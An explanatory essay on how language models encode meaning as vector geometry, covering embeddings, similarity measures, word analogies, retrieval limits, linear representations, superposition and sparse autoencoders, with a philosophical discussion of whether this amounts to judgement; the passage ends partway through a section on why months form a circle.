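# Meaning as Geometry in Language Models, and Whether It Amounts to Judgement

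## How a language model turns text into vectors and back into text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs. The program replaces each word with a list of numbers, transforms the lists many times, and turns the last one into probabilities. A list of numbers also marks a position, as two numbers mark a place on a map, so researchers describe this process as geometry. Words that people use in similar ways tend to end up close together.

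Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), traces the idea of representing a word's meaning with numbers to the psychologist Charles Osgood. In 1957 he described words by three ratings: how pleasant, how intense and how controlling the thing is. "Heartbreak" was rated 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6, which makes it a point in three-dimensional space. Linguists in the same decade added that words with similar neighbours in text tend to have similar meanings. Language models combine the two ideas, using thousands of dimensions.

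Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this amounts to. Some think that such a system has concepts and means something by its words, while others think that it only maps each input to a likely output. The unfinished sentence "A whale is a" illustrates the disagreement. A whale is a mammal, but in ordinary writing the word "whale" often appears near "fish", "shark" and "sea", so a program that relied only on which words appear together might be expected to answer "fish". An answer of "mammal" would still be little evidence that the program has concepts, because plenty of texts state outright that whales are mammals.

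### From prompt to vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, break the process into eight steps, from assembling the prompt (the text a user types, plus any standing instructions from the developer) to stopping. For a bare prompt like "A whale is a", the first substantial step is cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt would normally become four tokens, one per word, but rarer words and text in languages other than English break into more pieces. The German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but becomes 27 tokens, three of them for "Trägheit" (inertia).

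Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). The model uses a token's number in the list only to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token from then on.

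These tables are big even in small models. The one-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 100,278 tokens and 2,048 numbers for each, so its table contains about 205 million numbers. A parameter is any number that training can adjust. GPT-3, from 2020, used 12,288 numbers per token, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*.

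At this point, "whale" has the same vector in every sentence, whether the text is about the animal or uses the phrase "a whale of a time". The vector also doesn't encode the word's position in the sentence. The simplest way to include position is to add a second vector that represents it. Other designs add position information later, inside the layers.

### Dot product, distance and cosine

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each word's first coordinate is how often it occurs near "sea" and its second is how often it occurs near "milk". With made-up figures, let "whale" be (4, 3), "shark" (4, 0), "fish" (8, 0) and "cow" (0, 5). Each pair of numbers is a vector, which we can draw as an arrow from (0, 0) to that point. The arrow for "whale" has length √(4² + 3²) = 5.

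There are three common ways to compare two vectors:

- Distance is the length of the straight line between the two points. From "whale" to "shark" it is √(0² + 3²) = 3.
- The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For "whale" and "shark" it is 4 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 16.
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which leaves only the angle between the arrows. Here it is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

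| Pair | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale, shark | 3.0 | 16 | 0.8 |
| whale, fish | 5.0 | 32 | 0.8 |
| whale, cow | 4.5 | 15 | 0.6 |

"Fish" is by far the closest word to "whale" by dot product, but the furthest of the three by distance, behind even "cow". By cosine, it ties with "shark". The measures disagree because "fish" has a long vector. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in vectors made from counts, common words have longer vectors because they appear near more words, so the raw dot product favours them. Cosine removes that advantage. Calling two words "near" therefore has a definite meaning only once we specify the measure.

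Cosines computed from real word counts can clearly separate related words from unrelated ones. Jurafsky and Martin gave each word three coordinates, the number of times it occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and between "information" and "cherry" it is 0.018. Unlike the coordinates in these toy examples, those of a language model's embeddings are learned during training, and a single coordinate usually has no clear interpretation.

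### Through the layers and out again

The model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers to produce its output. The small model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* has 16 layers, and Jurafsky and Martin give a range from 12 to 96 or more. Nearly all current language models use some version of this design, which is called the transformer. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, and the layer adds to it. Part of the addition comes from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. The rest comes from a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

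Attention adds context to each word's vector. In the textbook's sentence about a walk along a pond with trees on the bank, "bank" starts with the same embedding it would have in a story about a robbery. Attention then uses the earlier word "pond" to shift the hidden state for "bank" towards the meaning "side of a river or lake". Information flows only from left to right, so in "A whale is a", the hidden state for "whale" can draw on "A" but not on "is".

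The vector for the final "a" begins as the embedding of one of the most common words in English, which has nothing to do with animals. But the model makes its prediction from this position, so any information about whales that it uses must reach this vector before the top of the stack. Jurafsky and Martin note that a token's vector mostly represents the token itself in the lower layers and usually represents the next token in the highest layers.

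After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of that hidden state with an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each result is a raw score, or logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the token is "mammal", the program appends it and runs the computation again on "A whale is a mammal" to get the next token.

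In the textbook's illustration, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" is added to the text, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model keeps adding tokens this way until it produces a special token that marks the end. Only the text and the hidden states computed from it change during this process, while the model's parameters stay the same.

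The text "A whale is a" could continue with "large", "marine" or "symbol" as well as with "mammal" or "fish". A model that gives "large" the highest probability has not misclassified whales, because the probabilities are estimates of what comes next in a text, which depends only partly on what kind of animal a whale is.

### Where the numbers come from

In pretraining, developers run the model over existing text, compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly so that this token would have had a higher probability. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) gives the example "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ___". If the model gives "fish" the highest probability and the text has "mammals", the correction changes the input vectors for words such as "sharks" and "dolphins", the output vector for "mammals", and many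 parameters in between. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 12 trillion tokens. No step supplies a definition of "whale", so whatever information the vectors hold about whales is there because it made text easier to predict.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. They also train it on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, which makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable. Post-training varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which followed several open models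 through these stages, lists preference training before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 and after it for Apertus 1.5.

Many recent models also train on reasoning problems, typically in mathematics or logic, where a program can check the answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more probable. One pass through the layers does a limited amount of computation, but each token the model writes goes back in as input, so a long calculation can spread over many passes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, note that this lets a model solve some problems that no single pass can solve.

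### The whale as a test case

Lake and Murphy tested two early models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, on 31 animals, including the whale. For each animal, they compared the probabilities of four categories (mammal, fish, bird, insect) in two sentence frames, such as "A squirrel is a" and "Squirrels are". BERT gave "mammals" the highest probability after "Whales are", but gave "fish" the highest after "A whale is a". For butterflies, the most probable category was bird in both frames.

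BERT ranked the right category first in 54.8% of the singular frames and 77.4% of the plural ones, where guessing would give 25%. Its singular and plural answers differed for 51.6% of the animals. GPT-2 did better on the singular frames (83.9%) and equally well on the plural ones (77.4%), but its answers still differed for 35.5% of the animals.

The embeddings were also inconclusive. In BERT, "dolphin" was closer to "mammal" (cosine 0.40) than to "fish" (0.32), but closer still to "fishes" (0.45). Lake and Murphy concluded that BERT depended too much on particular wordings to be credited with general knowledge about dolphins. Both models are tiny by present standards, and their scores don't show how a 2026 model would do. The method is more useful today than the results, because a system that classes whales as mammals should not change its answer when the noun becomes plural.

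Another test is whether a model can use its classification of a thing to draw inferences about it. *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly denies that a whale has a belly button. When told that a mammal has a belly button, the model corrects its answer. The new statement does not mention whales, so the link from whale to mammal had to come from what the model had already learned. The researchers had trained the model to make inferences of this type, but it needed no retraining to use the new fact. This result is harder to explain by the words that usually appear near "whale", though a sceptic could still reply that the training had taught the model a pattern for questions of that form.

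### The disputed claim

The sceptical case against language models often comes as an argument in three parts:

1. A language model stores meaning as position.
2. It selects its outputs by nearness and probability.
3. Therefore it applies no concept and judges nothing.

The first two parts are partly technical. Researchers can measure which words lie near each other at a given layer, using a given distance measure, and they can deliberately change a position to see whether the output changes. It is harder to measure whether "meaning" is the right name for what they find, and sceptics differ on this. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to coordinates in interstellar space, which refer only to one another and not to any territory. It says embeddings give a model a starting point for prediction "without having to encode meaning", which would make even the first part too strong.

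The second part is almost literally true of the last step, where the model scores a hidden state against every unembedding vector and a rule picks a token. But it leaves out how the model produced that hidden state, just as saying that a chess program finishes by playing the move with the best score leaves out how it calculated the scores.

The third part is philosophical. It depends on what it takes to apply a concept or to judge, which can't be settled by measuring cosines between vectors. It also doesn't follow from the first two parts without a further premise, something like "nothing that works by position and probability can apply a concept". The two sides disagree mostly about that premise.

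Millière and Buckner warn against a closely related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to argue that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. They say this argument leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. The three-part claim starts from the mechanism rather than the training objective, but it has a similar gap. Brain cells fire in response to the signals that reach them, yet few people conclude from this that humans never make judgements.

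Describing a model's computation in terms of vectors doesn't rule out that the model has concepts, but that is no evidence that it has them. Two people could agree on every number in the computation that led from "A whale is a" to "mammal" and still disagree about whether the model had classified the whale or only produced a likely word.

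## What nearness between vectors measures

In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words that differ in meaning also appear in different contexts. J. R. Firth made much the same point in Britain three years later. Linguists now call this link between similar contexts and similar meanings the distributional hypothesis. A reader who doesn't know the word "narwhal" can learn a good deal about it by seeing it where "whale" often appears, such as after "a pod of" or before "surfaced".

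The hypothesis describes a tendency. It doesn't define meaning or specify what kind of similarity the contexts reveal, and the second omission matters once a program turns contexts into distances.

### From counts to coordinates

The simplest method starts with a table that has one row and one column for every word. Each cell records how often two words occur within a few words of each other. Raw frequencies are misleading because "the" occurs near almost everything, so researchers usually compare each frequency with the one expected by chance.

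Suppose one word has a frequency of 0.01, another has a frequency of 0.02, and their joint frequency is 0.001. If the words occurred independently, their joint frequency would be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The actual figure is 5 times that. The natural logarithm of this ratio, here 1.61, is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

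Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close relative of PMI. They divide the difference between the actual and the chance frequency by the average of the two:

(0.001 − 0.0002) / ½(0.001 + 0.0002) = 1.33

The two formulas nearly agree when the ratio is close to 1 but diverge at the extremes. A pair of words that never occur together has a PMI of minus infinity but a value of −2 in the normalised form, which ranges only from −2 to 2.

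A table for 100,000 words has ten billion cells, far too many to use as coordinates, but most of its content repeats. For example, a made-up table for "whale", "shark", "cow" and "sheep" could have 1 in every cell where both words are sea animals or both are farm animals (including each word with itself) and −1 in every other cell. If "whale" and "shark" each get the coordinate 1, and "cow" and "sheep" each get −1, multiplying any two words' coordinates gives the number in their cell, so four numbers can replace the table's sixteen.

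Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) returns the same pattern scaled up by 4, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the table and 4 is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Real tables have many eigenvectors, and keeping only those with the largest eigenvalues gives each word a short vector.

Word2vec, the program that made word vectors popular in 2013, learns its vectors without building this table. One version goes through a text, raises the dot product between the vectors of words that occur together, and lowers it for *k* randomly chosen pairs per real one. Yet the result is nearly the same. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) recounts that Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that a perfect fit makes the dot product equal to the PMI minus log *k*. With five random pairs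 per real one, the word pair in the example above would get a dot product of zero, although its words occur together five times as often as chance predicts.

In 2025, Karkada and several co-authors showed that models of this type learn the leading eigenvectors of the normalised table. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is the word's entry in it multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. The geometry is therefore a compressed record of which words occur together. The 2026 paper finds that the same statistics also predict some shapes inside large language models, such as the circle formed by the months.

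Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions including a perfect fit, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as the words' PMI plus the logarithm of their joint frequency rises. In actual trained vectors, the correlation was only moderately strong, a little above 0.5.

### Why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near "queen"

In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a simple model of how often words occur together. In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is male. Each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring with another word by its own factor, regardless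 of the other attributes.

Suppose that two words meet 1.5 times as often as chance predicts if they agree on royalty and 0.5 times if they disagree, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. The word "princess" is royal and female, so its ratios are:

| Meeting | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| princess, king | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| princess, man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
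| princess, woman | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| princess, queen | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the figure for "king" by the figure for "man" cancels the gender factor and leaves 3, the effect of royalty. Multiplying 3 by the figure for "woman" gives 1.8, the figure for "queen". The same cancellation works for every other word in the vocabulary. Logarithms turn the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the PMI rows satisfy "king − man + woman = queen" exactly, and so do vectors that capture those rows.

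This also explains the odd earlier finding that the analogy survives when researchers delete every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman", and all other such pairs. In a model with eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender empties 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. "King" and "queen" also differ in how often they occur with the other words, and Korchinski and colleagues show that the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors. When they deleted such pairs from Wikipedia counts, accuracy on a standard set of 19,544 analogies hardly fell.

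They acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot, including words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that only apply to things that already have others. The arithmetic should work less well wherever attributes interact. The famous example is a fair illustration of the method, but the method works less reliably than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a 2014 alternative to word2vec, reached 75% on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger set called BATS.

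### Similar, related, synonymous, or of a kind

It is tempting to read "near" as "similar in meaning", but people use nearness as a stand-in for at least four relations between words or things:

| Relation | What it requires | Example | Does it hold in reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | shared properties | whale, shark | usually, but perhaps to a different degree |
| Relatedness | any regular connection | whale, harpoon | yes |
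| Synonymy | the same meaning | sofa, couch | yes |
| Category membership | being a thing of that kind | whale, mammal | no |

Co-occurrence reflects all four, and the mixture depends on what counts as a context. If the context is a whole document, "whale" and "harpoon" are close because they appear in the same books. If it is the immediately neighbouring words, "whale" is closer to "shark", which fits into the same slots in a sentence. Writers usually pick either "sofa" or "couch", so these synonyms may seldom appear together, and their closeness has to come from the neighbours they share.

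Nearness is worst at capturing category membership. The cosine between "whale" and "mammal" is the same in both directions, even though all whales are mammals and few mammals are whales. A high cosine doesn't indicate membership either. In Lake and Murphy's test of BERT, "dolphin" was closer to "fishes" than to "mammal".

### Opposites, negation and word order

"Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but both appear before "water" and "weather" and after "the soup is too". Under the distributional hypothesis, their vectors should therefore lie close together. This is reasonable because opposites are alike in most other ways. Both words are adjectives that describe temperature, and they apply to the same things.

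In the attribute model they would differ in a single attribute. If there are eight attributes of equal weight, each coded as 1 or −1, two words that differ in one of them have a cosine of (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75, whether that difference is trivial or reverses the meaning of a sentence. The direction from one word's vector to the other's still shows which attribute differs, but reducing the two vectors to a cosine discards that information. A weakness of cosine therefore isn't necessarily a gap in what the model has stored.

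Negation causes a similar problem for whole sentences. If a program represents a sentence by counting its words, "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish" differ by one word, and their vectors have a cosine of 0.94. This similarity suits a search engine, which should return both sentences for a query about whales and fish, but not a fact-checking program, which must distinguish them.

The sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical word counts, so the cosine between their count vectors is exactly 1. Adding up fixed word vectors also gives both sentences the same total, whichever vectors are used, because order doesn't affect a sum. A language model instead uses position and attention, which give "man" after "dog bites" a different hidden state from "man" at the start of a sentence, so the model can treat the biter and the bitten differently. Experiments are needed to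 show whether it does so reliably.

### Tversky's objections

The psychologist Amos Tversky criticised the idea that similarity is nearness in 1977, long before word vectors. Distance is the same in both directions, but people's judgements of similarity need not be. His subjects rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica resembled Cuba in location and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly alike.

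Cosine has the same problem. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, and so do Cuba and the Soviet Union, then each angle is about 26 degrees. The angle between Jamaica and the Soviet Union can be at most the sum, about 52 degrees, so their cosine must be at least 0.62.

Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. Similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with those that only one of them has. When A is compared to B, the features that only A has count for more than those that only B has. People knew more about China than about North Korea, so when they compared China to North Korea, China's many extra features counted for more and lowered the rating.

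Tversky conceded that the triangle inequality is hard to refute from ratings, since it requires adding distances and a rating of 8 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 4. The asymmetry is harder to explain away, and it rules out any account in which a judgement of similarity is just the distance between two fixed points.

Tversky's cases are evidence against a single fixed map of meanings, which a language model has only in its first layer. They don't rule out everything a program can compute from the same counts. In the worked example, the second word turns up near the first with a probability of 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, while the first turns up near the second with a probability of 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05, so the rarer word is a better clue to the more common one than the reverse. Language models output conditional probabilities of this sort, which can be as lopsided as people's ratings. A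 model's hidden state for "Cuba" also changes with the sentence, so it can be close to the one for "Jamaica" in a passage about islands and close to the one for "the Soviet Union" in a passage about the Cold War.

### What a cosine of 0.8 is worth

The cosine between two vectors may also be meaningless. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender systems, in which the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts whether the user will watch the film. If the user's vector is (2, 3) and two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot products are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second coordinate by 10 and dividing each film's by 10 leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. But the films' vectors are now (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1),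 and the cosine between them is 0.98.

Whether this matters depends on the training. One common objective penalises only the combined product of the two sets of vectors, so it cannot tell the two versions apart, and the cosines depend on an accident. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every film a cosine of zero with every other film. Another common objective penalises the size of each set separately, which leaves only one solution. Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models only. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, which is plausible, but it is a conjecture. (A language model's logits are also dot products between two sets of vectors, so the freedom to rescale one set and compensate in the other can arise there as well.)

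*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training, not from cosine similarity. If every film's vector must have length 1 during training, a rescaling would generally break that constraint, so the optimiser can't use it. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already happened. On vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and distance also rank neighbours in the same order.

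The proof has a gap, because stretching one axis and squeezing another can leave a vector's length unchanged. For example, this can turn the films (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With many films in varied positions, no such rescaling will keep them all at length 1, so the remedy should normally work.

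A given cosine doesn't mean the same thing in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from six widely used sentence encoders (models that turn a sentence into one vector) with human ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. All six encoders put the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But on a human rating scale from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

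A cosine cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs that high. Tacheny corrected most of this mismatch by fitting a curve from each model's cosines to the human scale. The corrected values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets where people had rated under different instructions, but the encoders remained comparable with one another.

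Rank order isn't fully reliable either. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines from BERT understate the similarity of common words compared with human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings. So a cosine of 0.8 between two words is almost uninformative on its own, but if a model places A closer to B than to C, that is usually some evidence that A is more similar to B.

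### Answers that one vector cannot pick out

Search engines apply nearness to whole texts. In a common design, a program computes one vector for each document in advance, computes another for each question, and returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines which sets of documents such a system can return at all.

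The problem is easy to see in one dimension, with four documents at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. The question's vector is then a single number. The top two documents are 3 and 4 if that number is positive, and 1 and 2 if it is negative. No question can retrieve any of the other four pairs.

More dimensions put more sets within reach. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, that there are *n* documents, and that for every possible set of *k* documents some question must score all of them above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

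d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of size *k*. Each set needs a question vector of its own, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points can keep that distance on a sphere. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, retrieving every pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 takes 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search mostly makes do with fewer than 1,000.

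The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the required gap. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) points to an older result that, with no required gap, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to return any set of *k* documents from a library of any size, so five dimensions would do for all pairs. But the gaps may be tiny: for pairs among 46 documents, the construction guarantees a gap of only about one hundred-millionth, which ordinary rounding could wipe out. Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* times the logarithm of *n*, the number of documents, is enough for nearly the largest possible gap. The number of dimensions therefore grows slowly with the size of the library and faster with the size of the sets that must be returned in every combination.

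To test real systems, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has exactly two correct answers, always drawn from the same 46 people. Those people can form 1,035 different pairs, and the questions cover nearly all of them.

A patient human reader would find the task easy, but the best single-vector models got at best about 20% of the right documents into their top 100. Even when they searched only the 46 relevant documents, none of them got all the right ones into its top 20. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, scored almost perfectly on the full set. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports the same pattern from a rerun.

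The theorem is a poor explanation for the models' failures. When the researchers dropped the text and adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models that failed had 1,024 or more. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the question vectors. They froze the document vectors and searched for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors would find at least 95% of the right documents, while the question vectors the models produced rarely found more than half.

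After training on LIMIT questions, one large encoder had learned them perfectly but found just 6.8% of the right documents for new questions, though it had seen all those documents in training. Wikum and colleagues allow that a different training set-up might do better. This evidence suggests that the space can usually represent the right answer, and that the hard part is mapping a new question to the right point.

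Nearness between vectors captures something about synonymy that word matching misses. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set of documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, which matches words, fell by more than 89%, against 38.9% for one of the encoders.

The failures on LIMIT also depend on representing a whole document with one vector. Wikum and colleagues tested a model that kept a separate vector for every token and matched each token of the question to the most similar token in the document. It found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. It also had a hidden state for each token, so it could compare "Hawaiian pizza" in a question with each mention of it in the documents.

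## How concepts are laid out inside a model

Cosine similarity compares two whole vectors, but a hidden state holds several pieces of information at once. In a gloomy sentence about hunting, the vector for "whale" may encode that the word is a noun, that it names an animal and that the passage is sad. Much research on the internals of language models assumes that each of these features has its own direction, and that the hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions that apply.

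### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, a name that spread after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others. Lee and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction.
- The weak version holds that some features are.
- The causal version concerns features with contrasting pairs of words, such as male and female. It holds that the differences within the pairs ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") share a direction, that a linear probe can detect the feature, and that adding the direction to a hidden state changes the feature in the output.

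A linear probe takes the dot product of a hidden state with one fixed vector and outputs yes if the result is above a threshold.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because failing to find one feature in one model is hardly evidence about other features or models. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

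A linear probe can miss information that a model represents linearly if the probe is trained on the wrong labels. For example, in a small GPT model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, which shows that the model did represent the board linearly.

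Even where a shared direction exists, it is usually approximate. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, studied networks that learn two features, shape and colour. They compared the direction from circle to square among red things with the same direction among blue things. In a simplified network whose equations they could solve exactly, the cosine between the two directions at the end of training is

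(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab))

Here *a* is the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone, and *b* is the same ratio for the outputs the network must produce. If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if combinations make no difference in the inputs or none in the outputs. Language has many such combinations. For example, "queen" can also mean a bee or a rock band, so the step from "king" to "queen" isn't quite the step from "man" to "woman". A probe trained on red shapes makes more mistakes with blue ones when the cosine is lower.

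### More features than dimensions

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of English presumably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and relies on most features being absent from any given text. The cosine between two random directions in this space is typically about 0.02 (1/√2,048) in size, so far more than 2,048 nearly perpendicular directions can fit.

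When the directions for different features are not exactly perpendicular, a probe for one feature picks up a little of every other feature present. If *k* others are present, the error from this interference can grow to *k* times the typical cosine between directions. To keep the error below a fixed limit, the cosines have to shrink in proportion to 1/*k*. Since the cosines of random directions shrink as 1/√*d*, the number of dimensions *d* has to grow as *k*².

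For *m* stored features, of which at most *k* are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough for linear probes to recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that this is nearly the best any arrangement can do. Squaring *m* therefore only doubles the dimensions, while doubling *k* quadruples them. If any method of recovering the features is allowed, the number of dimensions only has to grow as *k* log(*m*/*k*). So a model could store features linearly without linear probes being able to recover them.

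The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the direction that detects it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the hidden state (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 2 and with (0, 1.25) is 1, so two linear probes recover both strengths exactly. The probe for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the stored direction for "happy", but the two stored directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

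### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

If features are directions in superposition, a program might find them without being told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a much longer list of numbers. It is trained with a penalty that keeps most of these numbers at zero. Each number has its own direction, and the rebuilt hidden state is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its number. To work out what a number stands for, researchers look at which texts make it large.

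In the best-known result, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they artificially raised its value, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. They also reported features for security flaws in code, flattery and deception. The intervention is good evidence that the feature's direction affects the output, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder's list of features matches how the model itself divides up concepts.

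The penalty is one reason for doubt, because it can favour entries that don't match the model's own concepts. Suppose a model stores "red" as (1, 0) and "triangle" as (0, 1), and most red things in the data are triangles. An autoencoder can describe a red triangle, at (1, 1), with one entry for each concept or with a single entry that points along (1, 1). The penalty favours the single entry, even if the model never treats red triangles as a separate category. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that without the penalty, many different mixtures of entries would rebuild the hidden state equally well. The penalty reduces this ambiguity but generally doesn't eliminate it.

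An autoencoder also uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it back. As with "cat" and "happy", these can point in different directions, and neither is obviously the feature's true direction.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that autoencoder features cluster far more than random placement would produce and don't spread evenly in all directions. The simple picture of superposition doesn't account for this arrangement, since it only requires the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that a list of features is an incomplete description because their placement matters too.

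### Circles, spirals and ripples

Some information depends on how a whole family of points is arranged:

| Shape | What it encodes | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Rippled curve | historical years | word embeddings and large language models |
| Concentric shells | a token's position | GRUs, an older type of network |

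These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis if it requires each feature to have a single direction. A line can't represent the months properly, because it would put January and December at opposite ends. But Yao and colleagues note that a circle lies in a plane, which is as linear as a line. Anyone who allows features of two or more dimensions can therefore keep a version of the hypothesis, but will no longer have one number per feature.

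### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues derive the circular arrangement of months from the single assumption that how often two months appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. For example, January and February should appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

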